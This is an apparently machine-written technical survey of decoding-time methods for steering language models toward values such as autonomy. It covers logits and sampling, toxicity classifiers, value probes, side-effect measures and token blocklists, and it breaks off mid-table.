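# Decoding-time methods for steering language model outputs toward human values

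## How a model chooses its next token, and where steering can act

Decoding-time steering changes what a language model writes without changing the model itself. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a procedure called decoding uses those scores to choose one. Steering changes the scores, or the choice made from them, as the model writes. Early experiments targeted toxic language and positive or negative tone. Later work has broader aims, including honesty, safety and respect for people's own decisions, which are usually called human values.

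Language models need steering because people train them for a different task than they use them for. According to *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), training teaches a model to predict words in large collections of text, while users expect it to follow instructions helpfully and safely. A model that predicts human writing well will also predict the bad advice that writing contains.

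### From scores to a word

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often several. According to OpenAI's help page about biasing tokens, a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits.

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before any steering, is given the prefix "Dad refuses to move to a care home. You should". In this invented example, it gives the next token these probabilities: respect 0.30, ask 0.25, insist 0.25, trick 0.12, force 0.08. A real model would spread some probability over thousands of other tokens. The goal is to steer the model toward respecting the father's autonomy, his right to decide where he lives. As the words are usually understood, "respect" and "ask" leave the decision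 with him, "trick" and "force" take it away, and "insist" is arguable. Without steering, sampling from these probabilities would produce "trick" or "force" one time in five.

The model does not produce these probabilities directly. It gives each token a logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

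P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Logits of 2.32, 2.14, 2.14, 1.41 and 1.00 give the five probabilities above. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lowering a single logit changes every token's probability. Subtracting 1 from the logit of "trick" lowers its probability from 0.12 to about 0.05 and raises the other four probabilities in proportion to their previous values. "Force" therefore rises from 0.080 to 0.087, although its logit is unchanged.

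The decoder uses these probabilities to choose the next token. Greedy search always takes the most likely token, here "respect". Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Wang and colleagues note that both tend to produce repetitive, predictable prose, and that beam search suits translation or summarising better than dialogue or stories. Most open-ended writing therefore relies on sampling, which draws each token at random according to the probabilities.

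Pure sampling can derail a text because the thousands of very unlikely tokens in the tail of the distribution are individually rare but together come up often enough to cause problems. Truncation removes them before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so the set shrinks when a few tokens hold most of the probability and grows when it is spread across many. A fixed *k* lets in poor candidates when one token dominates and cuts good ones when the probabilities are nearly even. Temperature instead adjusts the shape of the distribution by dividing every logit by a number before softmax. A number below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it.

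| Token | Base | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| respect | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| ask | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| insist | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| trick | 0.12 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| force | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Some of these settings happen to help the father, but none depends on what a word means. Top-k removes "trick" and "force" only because the base model ranked them last. Top-p at 0.9 drops "force" and makes "trick" slightly more likely. If the base model had ranked "trick" first, greedy search would have chosen it every time.

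Each chosen token becomes part of the prefix for the next step, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step. For example, once the model has chosen "trick", the likely next words are about how to trick someone. Changing one early token can therefore redirect the rest of the text, which makes steering at this level powerful but hard to predict.

### Perplexity and KL divergence

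Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a reference model. It equals *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the text's tokens. If every token had probability 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured an average perplexity of 25.45 for unsteered text from GPT-2 Large and 32.41 after they steered it with a trained model of wanted text (the expert) and one of unwanted text (the anti-expert). Researchers often treat lower perplexity as a sign of better fluency, but repetitive text also scores low.

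KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each token's new probability divided by its old one. Zero means no change. Adding 1 to the logit of "respect" raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.54, and the KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.12. Adding 2 raises the probability to 0.76 and the divergence to 0.45, so the second step moves the model much further from the base distribution than the first did.

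### Before, during and after decoding

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups methods for adjusting a frozen model by when they act.

One can change the input before decoding. For the care-home question, one might add an instruction to leave decisions with the person they concern. URIAL, a prompting method in the survey, uses a single system prompt and three worked examples. Pan and colleagues credit it with results comparable to those of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

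Steering can also act after decoding, on finished text. A program might generate ten answers to the care-home question, rank them by how well they respect the father's wishes and return the best, or it might have a model rewrite an answer that fails to respect them. Because the program evaluates whole answers, it can catch advice that sounds respectful in one sentence and turns manipulative in the next. However, generating answers that are then discarded uses extra compute, and ranking can only select from answers the base model generated.

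During decoding, one changes the logits themselves. Many of the methods fit one pattern:

new logit = base logit + α × adjustment

The adjustment is a number for each token, positive for tokens to favour and negative for tokens to discourage. Alpha, the steering strength, sets how far the logits move. The extreme case is a blocklist, a fixed list of tokens that the decoder may never choose. Its adjustment is minus infinity for each listed token and zero for the rest. Other methods compute a new adjustment at every step from the text so far.

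Retraining changes the model's weights, which alters its scores for every later prompt. A change to the logits leaves the weights alone and lasts only as long as someone applies it. It also acts on the finished scores rather than on internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to those scores, so anyone can see which tokens gained and which lost.

The stages overlap. Pan and colleagues count changes to activations as a form of steering during decoding, while Wang and colleagues treat them as a separate family. The second division is more useful to someone who can see a model's scores but not its activations. Search methods are also hard to assign to one stage. In RAIN, the model evaluates its own partial text and can rewind and try again, while TreeBoN extends promising partial answers and drops weak ones. Both resemble reranking but act before the answer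 is complete.

The order of operations within a single step also matters. Liu and colleagues first truncate the distribution using the base model's own probabilities, then adjust what is left. This protects fluency because no adjustment can bring back a token from the unreliable tail, but it also means that steering can only reweight tokens to which the base model already gave a high enough probability. Suppose "listen" would be the best word for the father, but the base model gives it a probability of 0.001. Truncation removes it, and no value of alpha will restore it.

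### Why steer at this stage

The most practical reason to steer at decoding time is that nobody has to retrain the large model. Pan and colleagues note that fine-tuning can overwrite knowledge the model had, needs carefully chosen data and a lot of computing, and is impossible where a company keeps the weights private. They concede that newer techniques, which train only a small add-on, need much less computing. These techniques still require data and access to the weights. Several methods labeled "training-free" also involve some training, since they train a smaller helper model and run it alongside the large one at every step.

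Decoding-time steering also lets the target change from one user to the next. An advice service might strongly protect a father's autonomy when he is competent, but use a weaker setting or another target when he has advanced dementia and keeps leaving the gas on. The service can switch the adjustment between requests instead of training and storing a separate fine-tuned model for each policy.

Prompts share both advantages, so the main reason to adjust logits instead is alpha. An instruction has no equivalent setting for strength. Rewriting "respect his wishes" as "strongly respect his wishes" has some effect, but nobody can predict how much, and Wang and colleagues point out that slight changes in a prompt's format can shift a model's performance considerably. Alpha has an exact effect on the scores, as the example with "respect" showed, but a much less exact effect on the value. Doubling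 alpha does not give the father twice the autonomy, and in practice people find a workable setting by trial.

### What access it needs

Using the full range of methods requires access to every logit at every step and the ability to change them before the decoder picks a token. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own machines has both. Users of a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers, have only what the company exposes. The two relevant features are log probabilities, which let a developer read the scores of the most likely tokens, and logit bias, which lets a developer change them.

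Steering can work without access to every token's logit. In 2021, Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. They adjusted the probabilities of those 100 tokens and sampled from them, and toxicity fell to about the level they had reached with GPT-2, where they had every logit.

Logit bias is a less precise method. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, describes a parameter that takes a list of tokens, each with a number from −100 to 100 that the system adds to the token's logit before sampling. Values near 1 or −1 make a token slightly more or less likely, while the extremes effectively force or ban it. The developer sets the list once per request, so a bonus for "respect" applies throughout the answer, even in sentences where the word makes no sense. To adapt the bias to the text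 so far, a developer would have to request one token at a time.

Much of this access is gone on the newest hosted models. OpenAI's help page, updated in early December 2026, still describes logit bias for "supported Chat Completions models", without naming them. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September without support for log probabilities, custom temperature or custom top-p. The restriction applies whenever a model reasons before it answers, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, but developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, has no such exception, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* requires developers to leave out temperature, top-p and log probabilities altogether. Neither guide mentions logit bias, so developers have to test for it. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread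 on OpenAI's forum, got log probabilities from the older models GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4, though several of these returned errors when asked for more than one alternative per token.

Anthropic offers less control. Developers can send requests written for OpenAI's software to its Claude models, but logit bias and log probabilities have no effect. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers models up to the November 2026 release Claude Fable 5.2, lists both as "ignored". A developer who sends a list of banned tokens gets an ordinary, unsteered answer and no error message, and may wrongly believe the ban is working. Claude models from version 4.7 on also reject any temperature or top-p other than the default. Anthropic extended this restriction to its small, fast models with Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026. For that model, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that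 setting temperature, top-p or top-k can make a request fail.

Google opened access to log probabilities and then seems to have narrowed it. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, on 16 July 2025. In a later forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to return an error that log probabilities were "not supported for this model". J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found the same gap in both of those models, though log probabilities still worked on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers using the most capable hosted models can still write the prompt and rank or rewrite finished answers, but methods that recompute the logits at every step mostly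 require a model with downloadable weights.

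## Turning a value into a target that a decoder can score

A decoder can only act on numbers, so steering toward a value such as "respect the father's autonomy" requires first choosing a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the value. The choice of proxy matters because steering raises the score whether or not the advice gets better.

### Five kinds of proxy

The simplest proxy is a word list. For the care-home question, the list might raise the scores of "choose" and "prefer" and lower those of "force" and "trick". It can score every token immediately, and anyone can read and correct it, but it ignores the rest of the sentence. It would penalize "Don't force him to move" but not "Book the room and tell him afterwards", even though the second is the one that disregards his wishes.

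A classifier is a model that learns from texts people have labeled and returns a score for a whole passage. It can learn that "tell him afterwards" is a bad sign in this conversation but harmless in one about a birthday present. It also learns the labelers' mistakes. Because it scores passages rather than tokens, steering with it requires a way to judge an unfinished answer.

Two example corpora, one of wanted text and one of unwanted text, can capture patterns that nobody would think to list. Developers train a small model on each corpus and score each token by comparing the probabilities the two models give it. The score also reflects irrelevant differences between the corpora. If the respectful examples come from nurses' letters and the disrespectful ones from family arguments online, the score partly measures formality.

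A developer can define the target with a pair of written descriptions and no examples. In *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Trache (2026) ran one model under two contexts. One described a careful assistant who avoids hostile or demeaning language, and the other described an assistant whose answers often contain it. The proxy is the difference between the model's scores under the two contexts. A developer can rewrite the descriptions in a minute, but the result depends on what the model associates with the words. "Respects autonomy" might produce questions about what the father wants, or a refusal to give any advice.

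A probe is a small model that estimates a value from the large model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Probes can pick up information that the wording does not show, but they require access to the model's internals, and each new model needs a new probe.

### Toxicity and Perspective API

Toxicity became the usual target largely because a free tool could score it. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the tool, Perspective API, in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. A developer sends a short text and gets back a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The service can also score severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language.

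*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective's toxicity score does not correspond to agreement among annotators, to severity or to how common such comments are. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that eight in ten readers would call a comment toxic. Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real forum. The public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but annotators could apply the label for either reason alone.

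The tool's errors matter more for steering than for counting comments, because a steered model avoids whatever raises the score. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97. A decoder that minimized this score would tend to avoid mentioning gay people and allow the Hindi insult. The tool also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so abuse after that point would not affect the score.

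Jigsaw retrained the model behind its Perspective API without giving users a way to stay on an older version. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. A steering method could therefore appear to improve on an earlier one only because the two were scored by different versions of the model.

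Hartmann and colleagues also describe a circular process in which researchers label text with Perspective, build a system from the labels and then grade the system with Perspective. They count DEXPERTS as an example. A system built this way may score low on toxicity partly because it has learned Perspective's mistakes.

As of 5 December 2026, Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day and rules out direct help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to use it to score new methods, as earlier papers did. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which preserves a baseline for those snippets only.

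Perspective has no direct replacement. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covers eighteen. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, but its thirteen categories are fixed and OpenAI can change the model behind it. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights and classify text according to a policy the developer writes. They suit other values better, since the policy could describe pressure on an elderly parent instead of rudeness. But the developer has to define that pressure well, and any change in the policy's wording changes the measurement. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers alongside them.

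Even a perfect toxicity score would not protect the father from advice like "It's kindest not to tell Dad until the room is booked", which is polite but manipulative. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call avoiding toxic content "critically insufficient" as a goal for models that handle moral and cultural questions.

### Estimating what one user dislikes

People also disagree about what is toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. Using a single toxicity score for everyone averages out these differences.

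Trache tried to recover them from ratings. The data came from PRISM, in which participants talked to language models and rated the answers from 0 to 100. Each answer gets a dislike weight of one minus its rating as a fraction:

*d*ᵢ = 1 − *r*ᵢ / 100

The user's sensitivity to a category *c*, such as insult, is the average of the answers' Perspective scores for that category, weighted by dislike:

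*s*(*c*) = Σᵢ *d*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*c*) / Σᵢ *d*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the rating of answer *i*, and *p*ᵢ(*c*) is its Perspective score. Suppose a user rates three answers:

| Invented answer | Rating | Dislike weight | Insult | Profanity | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, with swearing | 90 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Dull | 40 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Condescending | 10 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

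For insult, the weighted sum is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.605, and dividing by the total weight of 1.6 gives 0.38. The same calculation gives 0.15 for profanity and 0.08 for threat. A plain average would have put profanity first, at 0.32 against 0.25 for insult. The weights reverse the order because this user liked the answer with the swearing.

Trache then compares each sensitivity with those of other users, because some categories, such as threat, tend to get lower scores than others. The category with the highest percentile becomes the user's main category and determines which pair of written descriptions steers the model. This can produce odd results. If this user's 0.38 for insult is higher than 70% of users' insult scores and their 0.08 for threat is higher than 95% of threat scores, the method treats the user as mainly sensitive to threats, although no answer scored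 above 0.10 for threat.

A deeper problem is that the formula does not account for what the user liked. Someone who rates every answer 50 has shown no preference, but still gets a sensitivity equal to the plain average of the scores. An answer that the user disliked for a factual error also counts as much as one disliked for its tone. Part of this can be fixed simply by calculating a second average, weighted by the ratings themselves, and subtracting it from the first. In the example, this gives +0.27 for insult and −0.36 for profanity, so the user seems to dislike insults and like swearing. The fix still cannot separate objections to factual errors from objections to tone, so Trache treats the profiles as inferences from behavior, not as stated preferences.

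### Values with two legitimate ends

The goal for toxicity is clearly to reduce it, but many values have no such obvious direction. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) groups 56 finer values under these ten, and the examples below come from those 56.

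| Basic value | Examples |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Freedom, choosing one's own goals |
| Stimulation | Daring, a varied life |
| Hedonism | Pleasure, enjoying life |
| Achievement | Ambition, success |
| Power | Authority, wealth |
| Security | Family security, health |
| Conformity | Politeness, obedience |
| Tradition | Humility, respect for tradition |
| Benevolence | Honesty, loyalty |
| Universalism | Equality, protecting the environment |

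Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, built test conversations around two pairs of opposing values, using dilemmas in which a reasonable person could choose either side. Self-direction conflicts with security when someone considers leaving a stable job for a freer one, or spending savings on a project that matters to them. Universalism conflicts with power when a manager can spend a limited budget on their own department or on something that helps the whole organization.

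The care-home question sets self-direction against security. Advice that bullies the father is easy to reject, but concern that he might fall on the stairs is reasonable. Reducing an accurate toxicity score to zero would do little harm, but removing all concern for security would produce advice that ignores the gas he left on. The target therefore needs an amount as well as a direction, and somebody has to choose that amount.

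Liscio and colleagues measure the balance by standardizing the two values' scores and subtracting one from the other. They acknowledge that a change in the difference cannot be tied to a change in one particular value. An answer that discusses both the father's wishes and his safety could score 2 on each value, and an answer about parking could score −1 on each. Both would get a difference of zero. Anyone steering toward a balance should therefore track the two scores separately. The unsteered model is also not a neutral starting point, since all three models they tested favored self-direction over security before steering.

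In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) define each target as a value paired with an intensity from −2 ("strongly rejects") to +2 ("strongly values"). They tested 32 values on ten models, mainly through prompts. Two similar values could rise together roughly as requested, but when the values were opposed, the models tended to favor one at the other's expense. When they set five targets at once, the value at +2 dominated, and most of the negative targets weakened a value without reversing it. A request for strong self-direction and a little security may therefore produce far less security than requested.

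Someone must also decide which values a question involves, and *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice. It uses a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another to score the relevance of 31 values, including Schwartz's ten, to the question. It keeps the top six and changes the language model's activations to write a comment from the standpoint of each. A second model then combines the comments or picks one. On a health benchmark, LLaMA2-7B's combined answers covered 36% of the relevant values, compared with 23% for a method that prompts a model to play different people. The prompting method did better on both Qwen models. The relevance scores also don't determine how to prioritize the selected values. For the father, the system might well select both self-direction and security, and somebody would still have to decide how much of each he should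 get.

### How accurately a model can read a value

Values are hard to measure in text. Kim and colleagues asked several language models to rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, on a scale from −10 to 10. For 48% of the texts, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. When the models instead ranked each text among others, disagreement fell to 29%, and agreement with human labels about the direction rose from 82.5% to 86.8%. Their standard procedure ranks a response three times, each time against five reference texts. This is practical for checking a finished answer but slow for scoring every candidate token.

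Probes are fast enough to run at every decoding step. Liscio and colleagues trained linear probes on about 67,000 texts from three datasets of short scenarios, arguments and model-written text, all labelled with Schwartz values. Across the three models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84, where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a text expressing the value scores higher than one that does not, so the probes put about one pair in six in the wrong order. Their F1 was 0.61 to 0.63. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that express the value, with recall, the share of texts expressing the value that the probe flags.

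The averages hide large differences between values. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on the four values in the test conversations:

| Value | AUROC | F1 | Rank correlation with labeled strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Security | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Universalism | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Power | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The probe ranks texts fairly well by security but poorly by power. A score that subtracts power from universalism includes the errors in both, so measurements on this pair are less trustworthy than those on self-direction and security. Liscio and colleagues trained the probes on standalone texts but applied them to conversations, and did not check the results against human judgments.

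Steering built on a probe with an F1 of 0.6 will still often fail. Suppose a model writes 100 answers about the father, and 20 of them respect his wishes. A probe with precision and recall of 0.6 flags 20 answers, of which 12 are respectful and 8 are not. Picking at random from the flagged answers raises the success rate from 20% to 60%, but two picks in five still fail. If only 5 of the 100 answers were respectful, the same error rates would give 3 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so the probe's flags would be less reliable when the model needs more steering.

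Stronger steering is likely to make the probe's errors more common in the decoder's output. A steered decoder favors high-scoring text, and some text scores high only because the probe is wrong about it. A test does not capture this effect, because its texts were not selected by score.

The circularity seen with Perspective can also arise when steering and measurement share labeled data. Liscio and colleagues used the same labeled texts to build their activation-steering directions and to train the probes that measured the effect. They used the probes only for measurement, but a labeling error could still steer the model the wrong way and make the result look like a success. Checking the output with people, or with a classifier trained on different labels, would help expose such errors.

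### When one value moves the others

Even an accurate probe for self-direction would not show how steering affects the other nine values. Chen and Shen propose measuring these side effects with the Value Alignment Tax. They built a dataset of 264 everyday scenes and 29,568 possible actions, each of which supports or violates a value. They have a model rate the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention, then convert the ratings into a score for each value. The gain is the average change in the target value's score.

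To find the tax, they record how much each value changed in each sample and calculate the rank correlation between every two values' changes. High correlations mean that the values move together. With the correlations in a table *R*, the tax for the whole system is:

nVAT = ‖*R*‖ / √10

Here ‖*R*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared correlations, and 10 is the number of values.

Chen and Shen used prompts with two, four or eight worked examples to steer four models on security, power, hedonism and stimulation. The nVAT ranged from 0.09 to 0.15, while the gain ranged from −0.18 to 0.83. A bigger change in the target did not reliably come with a higher nVAT. With eight examples on hedonism, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.83 and GPT-4o-mini only 0.06, but both had an nVAT of 0.13.

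These taxes are small. The reported figures must exclude each value's perfect correlation with itself, since including it would make nVAT at least 1. By the formula, the figures then correspond to a typical correlation of only 0.03 to 0.05 between two different values. Chen and Shen still find a pattern, in which conformity, tradition and security are often among the values most correlated with the rest. Comparing two runs with no intervention between them would help show how much of the tax is noise.

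The tax also counts helpful and harmful movement alike, and it misses any change that is the same in every sample. If steering toward self-direction lowered security by 0.3 in every sample, the changes in security would not vary, so they could not correlate with anything. Gain-normalized deviation, a second measure in the same paper, would detect this drop because it divides the average change in each other value by the gain in the target. For the father, it would show how much the model's concern for his safety drops for each unit of added respect for his choices.

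One of the paper's examples shows why such losses matter. At a crowded health fair, a model first offered to guide families to the services they needed. After prompts that discouraged power, its response was to wait quietly and let them manage alone. The prompts had reduced its helpfulness along with its tendency to direct people.

Chen and Shen also retrained Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. When the target was to suppress power, DPO had an average gain of 0.093 and an nVAT of 0.135, compared with −0.011 and 0.118 for fine-tuning. In the paper's text, they write that fine-tuning had the higher gain, which matches their results for stimulation but not for power.

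The prompts change the input, and both kinds of training change the weights. None of these interventions acts during decoding, so the figures do not indicate the size of the tax from logit steering. The measure needs only a model's judgments before and after a change, so researchers could apply the same formula to a steered decoder.

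## Banning words with a token blocklist

The bluntest way to use a word list is to ban every word on it, which requires no training data or second model.

### From a list of words to a mask

For the care-home question, a developer might start the list with "trick" and "force". These two entries aren't enough, because a decoder compares tokens, not meanings. "Tricks", "tricked" and "trickery" need their own entries, and so do variants in capitalization and spacing. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, counted six forms of an ordinary word: lower case, capitalized and all capitals, each with and without a leading space. The developer runs every form through the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and records the resulting tokens.

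At each step, the decoder masks the listed tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. In the example, "trick" and "force" had a combined probability of 0.20. Dividing the other probabilities by the remaining 0.80 raises "respect" to 0.375, and "ask" and "insist" to 0.3125 each. The ban raises "insist" and "respect" by the same factor, regardless of which is the better replacement.

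*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) calls the total probability of the allowed tokens *Z*. The KL divergence between the masked and base distributions is −log *Z*, which is 0.22 in this example. If the banned words had held 0.99 of the probability, *Z* would be 0.01 and the divergence 4.6. A low *Z* therefore means that the decoder is about to write something very unlikely under the base model.

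### A penalty instead of a ban

With logit bias, the developer can subtract a finite number instead, so that the word stays possible.

| Token | Base | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| respect | 0.300 | 0.343 | 0.363 | 0.375 |
| ask | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.3125 |
| insist | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.3125 |
| trick | 0.120 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0 |
| force | 0.080 | 0.034 | 0.013 | 0 |

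A penalty of 2 divides a token's odds by about 7.4. That nearly eliminates "trick" here, but a word with a probability of 0.99 would only fall to 0.93. The penalty has the least effect on words the model is almost certain to produce, which can help when a word has no good substitute but is a weakness when the word must never appear.

In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (2023), Jon, Variš and colleagues translated English sentences into Czech, then translated them again with a penalty on every content word in the first translation. They scored quality with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

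| Penalty | Penalized words that still appeared | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 46.5 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 46.0 |
| 1 | 62% | 42.6 |
| 2 | 46% | 35.5 |
| 3 | 30% | 26.8 |

Replacing the first quarter of the words barely lowered BLEU, but replacing the rest lowered it by steadily more. In a second test, Jon and colleagues penalized only the words that did not occur in a human translation, and BLEU rose from 46.5 to 49.4 at a penalty of 3. The text improved because the removed words were probably wrong, whereas the first test had removed good ones. The second test overstates how well the method would work in practice, since its lists came from the human translations, which a real user would not have.

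### Words made of several tokens

If a tokenizer splits "blackmail" into "black" and "mail", masking "black" would also block the phrase "black coffee", and masking "mail" would block that word in harmless advice about handling letters. OpenAI's logit bias parameter can't avoid this problem because its list stays fixed for the whole answer, so it can't ban "mail" only when it follows "black".

The remedy is to mask "mail" only when the decoder has just generated "black". Jon and colleagues store the banned words in a trie, a tree in which each path spells one word token by token. The decoder matches the text against the trie as it generates. When one more token would complete a banned word, the decoder penalizes that token for that step only.

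Tracking whole words this way worked better than penalizing every piece when the penalties were small. At strong penalties in the first test, penalizing every piece worked better. When about 30% of the banned words still got through, it scored 32.5, compared with 26.8 for whole-word tracking. This is probably because the trie acts only on the last token, after the decoder has already generated the start of the word.

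The same approach works for patterns with too many possible matches to list. *Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* describes a decoder that keeps a rolling window of recent text, detects patterns such as email addresses and credit card numbers, and masks the tokens that would extend them. *NCO*, a 2026 preprint from a lab at Yonsei University, presents a plug-in for handling negative constraints, or bans, during decoding.

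Banning one sequence of tokens can fail to block a word, because a model can usually spell it with another sequence, such as "bl", "ack" and "mail" for "blackmail". Jon and colleagues saw this in a translation model they had trained to avoid banned words listed in its input. An added quotation mark changed how a Czech word was split into tokens, and the banned word appeared anyway. Inflection was a larger problem. The model avoided the exact spelling of 91% of the banned words, but 25% of the banned words appeared in a different grammatical form. The model did not use a mask, but a mask on exact spellings would allow the same forms.

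### The Taboo test

In the game Taboo, a player describes a target word for others to guess, without using the related words printed on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) used 194 Italian cards to compare ways of enforcing such a ban. They tested two models with downloadable weights, Google's gemma-3-4b-it and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and ran the second with and without reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer. Descriptions were limited to 30 words.

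Their fixed-mask decoder reduces each forbidden word to its stem before the model starts, then masks, for the entire description, any token that begins with the stem or is a prefix of it. The second decoder lets the model finish a word, then compares that word's stem with the forbidden ones. If they match, it goes back to the word's first token, blocks that token at that position only, and continues from there.

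For comparison, Candussio and colleagues also listed the forbidden words in a prompt that told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root. This table shows the share of descriptions that followed the rules, with no forbidden word, no related form and no use of the target word itself:

| Model | No ban | Prompt | Fixed mask | Check after each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
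| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

Masking did best in the first two rows, while the prompt did best when gpt-oss-20b could reason. Most of the masked failures occurred because the model used the target word, which neither the blocklist nor the prompt had forbidden. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target in 12.9% of unrestricted descriptions, 17.5% of masked ones and 3.1% of prompted ones. When a mask removes the obvious words, the target itself may become the next most likely choice. Adding the target to the blocklist would prevent this, but a developer would have to foresee the problem to do so.

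The fixed mask also blocked words unrelated to the card. For the target "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, one forbidden phrase was "per la miseria". The program treated "per" (for) and "la" (the) as forbidden stems and masked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and "larghezza" (width). On average, the mask blocked only 469 of the vocabulary's 262,145 tokens per card, but that share doesn't reflect how often the model uses each token. The decoder that checks finished words leaves "per" and "la" available but requires some rewriting.

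A description that obeys the rules is useless if nobody can guess the word. Candussio and colleagues gave each description to both models as judges and recorded how often the target's first token was among the judge's ten most likely guesses:

| Description written by | Judge | No ban | Prompt | Fixed mask | Check after each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it | gemma | 24.7% | 11.3% | 17.5% | 17.0% |
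| gemma-3-4b-it | gpt-oss | 9.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gemma | 17.5% | 18.6% | 24.2% | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss | 6.2% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | gemma | 21.6% | 16.5% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
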